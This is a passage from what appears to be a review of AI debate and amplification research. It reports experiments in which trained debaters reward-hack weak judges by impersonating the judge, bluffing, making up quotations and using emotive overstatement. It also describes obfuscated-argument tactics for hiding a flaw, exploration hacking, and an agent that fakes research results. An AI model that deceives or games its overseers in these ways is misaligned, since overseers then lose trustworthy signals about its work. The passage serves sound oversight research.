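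Training changed the debaters and consultants in different ways. Debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story. Consultants quoted less, though that trend was barely significant, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first. The researchers then replaced the judge with GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Across the training checkpoints, the debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. The consultants' correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

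Refutation again seemed to matter little, since the judge did just as well with one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply.

An earlier experiment, which Anthropic reported in 2023, is harder to interpret. It used reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Claude 2 on the same kind of question. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but Anthropic was also training the judge on the correct answers, and it found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. The 2024 experiment never trained its judge on the new debaters' speeches, so its improvement had to come from the debaters.

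In both experiments, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the results can show whether training makes debates more informative, but not whether it makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### Alice, Bob and a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most thorough test so far of debaters who choose their own answers. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters. As Alice, it solved a competition-style mathematics problem. As Bob, it read the solution and wrote a critique. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. Both debaters could reason privately, and only their visible text reached the opponent and the judge. The judge's weights never changed.

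To train both roles, Alice and Bob, at once, the researchers picked a random turn in a debate and kept everything before it. They then sampled several versions of that turn and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. The model learned from the differences in reward between the versions. About half of each batch trained Alice and half trained Bob.

On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model supervised a stronger one. In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. In a separate reference run with ground-truth training, Alice's reward came from the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. In the other runs, the key was used only for measurement.

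| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 4 | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.30% |

The paper's summary describes this as recovering 45% of the gap. The gap is the accuracy the developer loses by relying on the judge instead of the answer key, which is 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 points. Debate gained 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 points, or about 45% of 4.67.

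The percentage is a ratio of two small differences, so a small error in either can change it a lot. The result for ground-truth training comes from a single run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 75.85%. If that were the true figure, the same gain from debate would be 66% of the gap. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its own interval, 73.69%, debate would have recovered only 23%. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. I trust the direction of the result more than the percentage.

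### Why a steady judge matters more than two points

Those peaks make the baseline look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the answer key to find when accuracy was highest in each run. A developer who needed an AI judge would have no answer key and would probably keep training past the peak.

In the baseline, Alice learned to hack the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

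Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's agreement with the answer key, which they measure with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

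In an invented example, 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right. At first the judge approves 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. Later it approves all 70 right answers and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. Alice's approval rate rises from 75% to 97% although her answers are no better, and the coefficient drops to 0.27. From then on, the judge's approval gives training little information about which answers are right.

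With Bob participating, the judge's agreement with the answer key lasted much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. A developer could stop training at almost any late point and get a good model. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the impersonation did not appear.

Debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice, so some of the delay in hacking may reflect slower learning. The change in Alice's behaviour suggests that slower learning isn't the whole explanation, but a baseline trained at the same slow pace would be a cleaner test.

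The experiment also gives some evidence about whether training is stable. Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters might forget how to expose lies and then lose to a liar. Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Both players improved early, and after about 40% of training their win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles. The opponents were only 5% of the training run apart, so a slower cycle could have gone unnoticed.

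In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and sometimes revealed the instruction. But solving the problem was an easier way to win, and with training she reached about her usual peak accuracy. The baseline also recovered before it started hacking. This is a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to retrain than one that is following a prompt.

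### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge could hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on what the players told it. Without Bob, Alice hacked this judge very quickly. A critique from Bob slowed the decline, and letting Alice answer the critique slowed it further. With all three turns, training with the weakened judge produced a model nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and two turns.

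The extra turn gave no benefit in early experiments with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues had likewise found that rebuttals added nothing to prompted debates. The result with the weakened judge is the best evidence so far that rebuttals can help in training.

The players' arguments were less encouraging. In the two-turn game with the weakened judge, Bob mainly bluffed. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. In the three-turn game, where Alice could reply, she used bold type, capitals and accusations, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than in the two-turn game. The experiment doesn't establish why, though the two players' exaggerations may have partly cancelled out.

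### Keeping the critic in check

Even with the normal judge, Bob needed a word limit. In early runs without one, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Accuracy also collapsed in these runs, according to a post about the work by Kenton and colleagues.

A critic that always wins would ruin the training, because if the judge rejects every solution, Alice gets zero for right and wrong answers alike and has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore penalised Bob for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits worked, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. They conclude that with current models and rules, debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless something restrains the players.

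A word limit also restricts honest criticism. A subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and if the critic can't explain it, the judge will approve the flawed proof.

Bob had little reason to be honest, because he earned more whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, even if she was right. In the 2018 game, he could have given the same answer as Alice. One version of his instructions here told him to confirm correct solutions, but whichever version he received, he often conceded early in training and rarely did by the end.

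Kenton and colleagues accept this. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and point out that the developer will discard him and keep only Alice's first answer. That is reasonable as long as his attacks hurt wrong answers more than right ones, but it means the experiment doesn't support the original hope that both debaters would learn to tell the truth.

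A further experiment suggests that truthful criticism is hard to teach through a judge. The researchers froze Alice and used the answer key to train Bob alone. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy, for him to learn how to convey the truth.

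### A critic that attacked everything

Another team trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time and got a more troubling result. Kenton and colleagues describe that study as the closest parallel to their own. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. As in the DeepMind experiment, one copy proposed a solution and the other criticised it.

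The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose to a level between the baseline without a critic and ground-truth training. But the judge got worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions as the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a four-turn version, the critic would begin by agreeing with the solution, then attack it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, also got worse, but more slowly.

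The proposer could improve while its judge deteriorated because training compares several attempts at the same problem and needs only a difference in average reward between correct and wrong ones. Suppose the judge approves 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training still favours them. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge approved no solutions, learning would stop.

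The result is preliminary because the published curves come from a single random seed and the team had spent more effort refining the prompts for debate than for the baseline. The problems came from a dataset called MATH and were easy for the model. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Some of the improvement might therefore come from a capable model learning to work within a tight limit, which would require less from the judge than teaching the model new mathematics.

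### Picking the best of many arguments

Reinforcement learning is expensive, and when a run fails it can be hard to tell whether the game or the training settings caused the failure. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute called best-of-N, which samples N solutions from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Increasing N selects more strongly for solutions that the judge scores highly, roughly as more training would.

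To include a critic, they sample several critiques of every solution and have the judge score each pair. The result is a tree with solutions as branches and critiques as leaves. Here is a small invented one, in which the numbers are the judge's probability that the solution is correct:

| Solution | No critique | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong, but well presented) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
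| B (right) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| C (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

In this tree, a proposer without a critic does best by choosing A, which is wrong. An ordinary critic might produce either critique, so each solution is worth the average of its scores, and the proposer should choose B, which is correct. An optimised critic always uses the most damaging critique of each solution, so each is worth its lowest score, and B is still the best choice.

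Optimising can also do harm. Suppose critique 2 of solution B is persuasive but wrong, and B's two scores are 0.9 and 0.1. B still has the highest average of the three solutions, at 0.5, but it now has the worst minimum score, so the proposer switches to C.

The real trees had 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and some also had 20 rebuttals of each critique. With rebuttals, a tree took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question, so the main experiment used only 28 questions. The debater was usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a smaller Qwen model that answered with a single word. The researchers calculated how often each item would be the highest-ranked of n items drawn at random with replacement, rather than always taking the top item in the pool. The item ranked i-th from the bottom of a pool of 50 wins with probability (i/50)<sup>n</sup>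 − ((i − 1)/50)<sup>n</sup>. With n = 10, the top item wins about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice.

When the proposer faced the judge alone, more selection made its answers less accurate on programming problems but about 20 points more accurate on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, and it reduced the damage from judge hacking on programming problems and formal proofs in the Lean language. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Arcadia Alignment also tested whether debate helped only by giving the proposer more text. On programming and puzzles, debate beat a lone proposer with a larger thinking budget, but on Lean proofs the larger budget worked better.

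Optimising the critic made no clear difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. A follow-up comment on the post suggests that much of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many critiques, which reduces the effect of chance in any one critique. Selecting the most damaging critique added little, except possibly on programming problems with a rebuttal.

In one published example, a critique apparently persuaded the judge to reject a wrong formula with a calculation that was also wrong. The formula was for the average length of a random walk that visits every point of a tree, and the proposer had guessed it after fitting it to a single sample. For a tree with two points attached to a centre, it gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 and found no error there, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4, and the judge's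 estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end point and then four more on average to reach the other.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict most sharply on whether the critic has to learn. In Arcadia Alignment's trees, an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as an optimised one. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics were no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic, Bob, has to train alongside Alice.

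The amount of optimisation might explain this. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together form a fixed grader, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed grader. Selecting from 50 solutions may be much too weak to find them. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic might matter once the proposer starts to exploit the ordinary one, and it doesn't regard its null result as conclusive.

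Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so a trick that works on one problem can't carry over to the next. This could be a serious omission, because when Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. Impersonating the judge is a trick that could work across questions, so best-of-N would tend to underestimate it.

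The two reinforcement learning experiments disagree less than they first appear to. In both, an unrestrained critic learned to overwhelm the judge. When DeepMind limited the critic's words, the judge remained reliable. The critic also had the last word in DeepMind's two-turn game, so speaking last can't by itself explain why the judge failed in the Qwen experiment. The difference between the judges may matter more. DeepMind's normal judge worked through the mathematics step by step, while Llama 3.1 8B was swayed by emphatic language, as DeepMind's weakened judge was. This fits the suggestion by Elasky and colleagues that a critic helps only when the judge checks its claims. But the experiments also differed in their models, problems and training methods, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

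All three teams used tasks with checkable answers so that they could measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery on subjective questions. But mathematics may have made debate look worse in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a wrong step does not always lead to a wrong answer. Even after Bob exposed a real flaw, the judge might still have had to solve the problem. A critic could be more useful on tasks where a single flaw is enough to reject the work.

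For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues propose training with smaller models and using a more powerful model, kept out of training, to score the results. This would show whether the trained model had fooled the weaker judge, but not whether it had learned to exploit a mistake both judges make.

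## Have the repairs to debate theory been tested?

The trained debates of 2024 to 2026 ended after a few turns, but the theory's strongest claims are about debates in which the debaters keep narrowing a dispute until a person can settle it. Experiments with people had already found a serious problem with that kind of debate before any model could debate well.

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI had debaters who understood physics argue before judges who did not (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020, *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*). One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

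The team soon stopped comparing debate with a baseline. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. When judges fell short, the team looked for the dishonest tactic responsible and changed the rules to stop it.

In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the team made both sides list their claims and continue the debate on a single disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air together if the opponent attacked the spill, but only the ice if the opponent attacked the increase in displacement.

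The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. With people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy. In theory, with players of unlimited ability, this rule extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which most theorists believe is larger.

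### A flaw that neither side can find

One tactic still worked after all the changes to the rules. Barnes and Christiano called it the obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater makes a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but neither debater can say which step is wrong.

Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can tell that x is not prime by running a fast test that doesn't find its factors. Alice still claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor x to know which, and RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible. When Alice and Bob were counting primes, Bob could always find the false half because the theorem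 applies to debaters with unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. But they also give a general method for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement S that both debaters consider 50% likely, and asserts both "S" and "if S, then F". The second assertion is false if S is true, and the first is false if S is false, but Bob can't tell which. Alice then defends each assertion in the same way, with a new 50%-likely statement each time. Every round doubles the number of assertions and leaves exactly one of them false, so after ten rounds 1,023 out of 1,024 are true. If Bob chooses his path at random, he has about a 0.1% chance of reaching the false one.

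The judge can't solve this by rejecting arguments on vague suspicion, because a liar could then defeat any long, true argument by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The honest arguments in these debates were long. In the team's published examples, the honest side had already made about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

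Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. They published examples but no win rates, and a reply under their post acknowledged that they hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. This is good evidence that people can use the tactic, but it doesn't show how often trained models would discover it.

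Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can establish only what that debater could have checked by going through the whole argument. In terms of complexity theory, theorists had hoped debate could reach PSPACE or NEXP, but this limit lowers the ceiling to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can toss coins. Barnes and Christiano thought the limit would matter in practice because experts are often justifiably 90% confident of things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step.

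### Writing the whole argument down

The first repair, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, keeps this lower ceiling. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however large the problem grows.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out her entire reasoning in steps a person could judge. Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and a person rules on that step alone. Bob can check every step, so Alice can't hide a flaw in any of them. The paper's example is a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Human raters would see a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract. The team also extended the result to human judges whose answers vary at random, and checked the main theorem for that case in Lean.

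The drawback is that Alice has to write out her whole argument before Bob raises any objection. For a large change to a program, she would have to document how and why every part works. Some arguments that people could follow step by step are far too long to write out in full, and recursive debate was meant to handle those.

The opponent may not always be necessary. Classical results about checking a single powerful prover no longer hold when the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement, and competition between provers was a way around this. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient single-prover proofs for such computations.

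The closest thing to a practical test is the solution-and-critique format that Elasky et al. and Kenton et al. used. But their judges read the whole solution and their critics could say anything, so the experiments don't show whether a judge can safely rule on one disputed step without looking at the rest.

### Probabilities instead of accusations

The second repair brings recursion back. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced prover–estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks the part where she thinks Bob's estimate is most wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Alice earns points, and Bob loses the same number, when he contradicts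 himself and, at the end, when a person's verdict differs from his last estimate.

In a small invented example, the claim is that at least two of three studies support a drug. All three do, and Alice says the claim is true. The debate has one split, followed by a human check. The rules give later payments more weight, here 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

Bob lies and gives the claim a probability of 0.2. Alice first receives 1/4 of the probability that Bob gave her answer, or 0.05. She says that 0.2 is too low and lists the three studies. To stay consistent, Bob says there is a 20% chance that all three support the drug and an 80% chance that only one does, with each equally likely to be the one. He succeeds, so this round pays nothing, but he has now given each study a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 0.47, of supporting the drug. Alice picks a study and says that 0.47 is too low. A person reads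 the study and finds that it supports the drug, so Alice receives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

Bob could also have lied at the start and then told the truth about the studies, or told the truth throughout. The table shows Alice's average payments in each case.

| What Bob does | Opening | Consistency | Human check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lies, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
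| Lies throughout | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Telling the truth costs Bob the least. The weights grow so that catching him late more than makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

Suppose Alice makes her obfuscated argument about x. Bob knows that x isn't prime, so he gives her claim a probability of 0. He doesn't know which of the ten ranges contains the factor, so he gives each "no factor here" a probability of 0.9. These numbers are consistent, and Alice doesn't know which range it is either. If she picks one at random and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. Bob can therefore defeat the argument by reporting his uncertainty honestly.

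### True arguments that fail

Suppose instead that x is prime, and Alice defends this with the same ten ranges. A dishonest Bob can give the same numbers as before. Each 0.9 is now wrong by only 0.1, so the human check gives Alice 0.1, while an honest Bob would have given her 0.25. So Bob does better by lying, and a true argument loses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Alice's argument needs all ten parts to hold, so its ρ is 10, but the weights in these examples assume a ρ of 2. If designers set the weights for a ρ of 10, Bob will prefer to tell the truth. But Alice's reward for a true argument is 1 ÷ ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where d is the number of successive splits. With one split, her reward falls from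 1/4 to 1/100, and each further split makes it ten times smaller. As the reward shrinks, a useful training signal requires more debates.

Other arguments are stable no matter how many parts they have. If two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, whether there are thirty or three thousand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect much reasoning from evidence to be stable in this way. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest that debaters could write proofs in Lean instead.

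The protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when they fail the stability condition, so it rejects both. Alice still can't profit from a false argument, but the method becomes less useful, perhaps considerably so. In the 2020 physics debates, a single error among dozens of claims could overturn an honest argument, which suggests that many of those arguments were unstable. The protocol might reject the arguments it was meant to rescue, unless the honest side could find a more stable way to make the same case.

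The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three other researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

### An estimator that nobody knows how to train

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice depends on a Bob whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists by describing how to construct him. The construction starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. It then repeatedly finds a pattern that Alice could use to tell his probabilities from the truth and adjusts the probabilities to remove it. The number of corrections is limited, so for a fixed number of parts per split, the finished Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice.

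But every correction requires the true answers, and computing those takes exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their algorithm "cannot be run". They have shown that a suitable Bob exists, but not that any practical training method would find him. The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten.

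The result also assumes that Bob adapts to Alice's strategy after she has chosen it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, with Alice as the leader and Bob as the follower. The practical advice accompanying the theorem is to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

### What a developer would still have to show

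A developer who wanted to rely on debate would need evidence for much more than the theorem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that evidence would be. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In the sketch, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, perhaps by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the machines.

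The developer would first have to show that training had reached an equilibrium. A plateau in rewards isn't enough, because it could also result from exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids some winning arguments. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater, Alice, and training the other, Bob, further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob probably hadn't been missing many winning arguments. However, they know of no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking.

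Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by the people who judge the final claims to average out over training, so they worry about systematic ones. They also leave the evidence for stability blank. The iceberg trick is possible again because prover–estimator debate has no cross-examination. Alice could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next, and a person who sees only the last subclaim would not notice.

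Finally, the model has to stay honest after deployment. Under the sketch, developers continue the debates and the training, and restrict the agent to work where a few undetected errors can't cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly. Engineers in older safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify systems they have already built.

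### A first trained test

Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) were the first to train language models on prover–estimator debate. They used the reading questions from QuALITY, as several earlier studies had. Alice and Bob both began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has one billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. Alice broke down the claim that a given answer was correct, Bob gave probabilities, and two much stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge.

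Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Bob learned in every round from the judge's verdicts on the subclaims. His penalty was the Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth, so always answering 0.5 would give him a score of 0.25. Alice trained with reinforcement learning every fifth round, so she had at most 20 updates.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and his Brier score fluctuated throughout. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her KL divergence, a measure of how far her behaviour had moved from the original model's, barely changed. Guan and Hou say that a frozen Alice would probably have done about the same. Runs with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models went no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds.

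Guan and Hou conclude that gradient training can't necessarily find a game's equilibrium. Their summary goes further, saying that the agents converged on "degenerate strategies", exploiting Bob's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. The measurements don't support the claim of exploitation, because an Alice who had learned to exploit Bob would have earned more and moved away from the original model, and she did neither. The debates were certainly uninformative, but the agents seem not to have learned the game at all.

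Guan and Hou also argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, though they list the small models among their limitations. A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter run suggests that the model's limited ability was a large part of the problem. Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 0.5 even though he could read the passage. The theorem guarantees success only if Alice can answer every subclaim and break the problem down in a stable way. Alice could do neither in this run, so the experiment could not refute the theorem, and Guan and Hou say they have not refuted the framework.

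The experiment also left out the problem the protocol was designed to solve. The debates were shallow, nobody planted hidden flaws in them, and the paper gives no results for the ordinary debates it describes as a comparison. Bob's training also differed from the theory: he learned directly from the judge's verdicts instead of from winning or losing points against Alice. This should have made his task easier, so his lack of progress is a little more worrying.

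They are still right that proving a good Bob exists does not show how to train one, which follows from the theory without any experiment. But the results are weak evidence about whether capable models could learn the game. Kenton and colleagues trained much stronger models on a simpler debate, and both players improved. A better test would use models of similar strength, and Guan and Hou propose sensible steps for it. They would first make sure the judge's verdicts are consistent, then train Bob alone until his probabilities are reliable, and only then train both players together and test them on arguments with hidden flaws.

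### Learning from verdicts alone

Earlier theorists mostly asked which answers a judge could verify if the debaters already knew how to debate. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask what the debaters can learn. In their model, questions arrive one at a time, and the debaters don't know in advance how the judge will respond to an argument. They see each verdict but never the correct answer, and the measure of success is how many wrong answers they propose over time.

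Lechner and colleagues are motivated partly by the view that an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world than from an ability to solve extremely hard computational problems. They therefore think a theory of oversight should centre on learning. Their view resembles what Barnes and Christiano had said about experts.

One example shows how a natural-looking goal can fail. Alice must answer a single yes-or-no question and has two possible arguments. With the sound argument, the judge always gives the true answer, whatever Bob replies. With the weak one, the judge accepts whatever Bob says. Alice starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only when she loses. If Bob always objects, every wrong answer loses immediately, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If Bob always agrees with her, she has a one-in-four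 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument, in which case she wins and repeats the mistake forever.

Bob might agree with Alice because the goal is to minimise his worst-case losses. In the worst case, Alice is always right and Bob loses every round whatever he does, so agreeing counts as optimal. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the losses Bob could have avoided, which they call regret. This matters more for the theory than for current experiments, where training rewards Bob for the rounds he actually wins and gives him a reason to object.

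Even with that correction, competition isn't always the best way to learn. Lechner and colleagues construct a problem in which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, however long they play, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge are wrong at most once. The example is artificial, and it assumes that both debaters want to find the truth. A developer who could count on that would need debate much less.

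Their results on faulty judges may matter more. They define a debate learning dimension, d, as the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee when the judge is always right and the debaters choose their moves without randomness. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes on some problems grows in proportion to k × d. With a d of 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, that means about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer except where it has been corrupted, the total would be closer to 100.

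Wrong verdicts can do harm even when no clever adversary chooses them. In another of their examples, debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. When a random selection of verdicts is wrong, they make at least one and a half times as many mistakes as the judge does. This is some evidence against the hope that random errors will cancel out. But these problems were built to be hard, and in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's answers improved even though the judge was often wrong. Researchers could directly measure how sensitive debate training is to wrong verdicts on realistic tasks by corrupting a known share of a judge's verdicts and seeing how much accuracy the trained model loses.

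## Does splitting hard questions into easy ones work, as iterated amplification assumes?

Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, relies on a person's ability to split a hard question into easier ones, whereas debate relies on an opponent to expose a bad answer.

### One question through two rounds

The loop starts with a person, H, and a model, X, that answers at random. In the amplification step, H answers a question with help from copies of X. In the distillation step, X learns to give the same answer alone. Asking a person every time would be slow, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate the way H splits questions and combines answers. Four processes run side by side:

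1. Draw a question. H puts a fixed number of subquestions to X, one after another, and then answers the original question. Record everything H does.
2. Train H′ to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. Draw more questions and let H′ answer them with X's help.
4. Train X to give those answers directly.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small tasks. In one, a rule sends each of 64 numbers to a different number, and the question is where a number ends up after k steps. The expert, H, can look up a single step. For more steps, H knows only how to halve the problem, for example by splitting four steps into two and then two more.

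Suppose the rule sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 to 5, and the question is where 1 ends up after four steps. In the first round, H asks X where 1 ends up after two steps. X guesses, so H's answer to the four-step question is worthless. But H can answer two-step questions without X, by looking up 1 → 4 and then 4 → 2. X trains on many such answers and learns to take two steps at once.

In the second round, H asks X again. X answers that two steps lead from 1 to 2, and that two more lead from 2 to 5. H answers 5, which is correct, and X trains on that answer. No one outside this process ever supplies the answer to a four-step question. X can soon take four steps at once, which lets H handle eight. Five rounds cover every question up to 63 steps. In the actual experiment, the processes ran continuously, so the rounds overlapped.

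### What the loop takes for granted

Iterated amplification needs hard questions to break into parts that a limited overseer can handle. Christiano and colleagues allow the split to be very inefficient and the copies of the model, X, to work one after another. If ten copies do 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. In their example of comparing two transit designs, the human overseer, H, would ask about usefulness, costs and risks, and each of those questions would split further. H would then decide how much each consideration matters, and X would learn those value judgements along with the facts.

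The loop also needs distillation to preserve the overseer's good qualities. The model X sees only questions and final answers, and the developer discards the decomposition after training. Christiano and colleagues point out that X may solve the task in a totally different way from the human H. They count this as an advantage, because working through the parts separately is often slow. But a person can therefore approve every step behind the training answers and still know little about how X reaches its own.

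Even accuracy is at risk, because X is always slightly worse than the team it imitates, and the team needs several right answers from X at once. If X were right on 99% of two-step questions and nothing corrected its errors, accuracy would fall to 98% on four-step questions and 85% on thirty-two-step questions.

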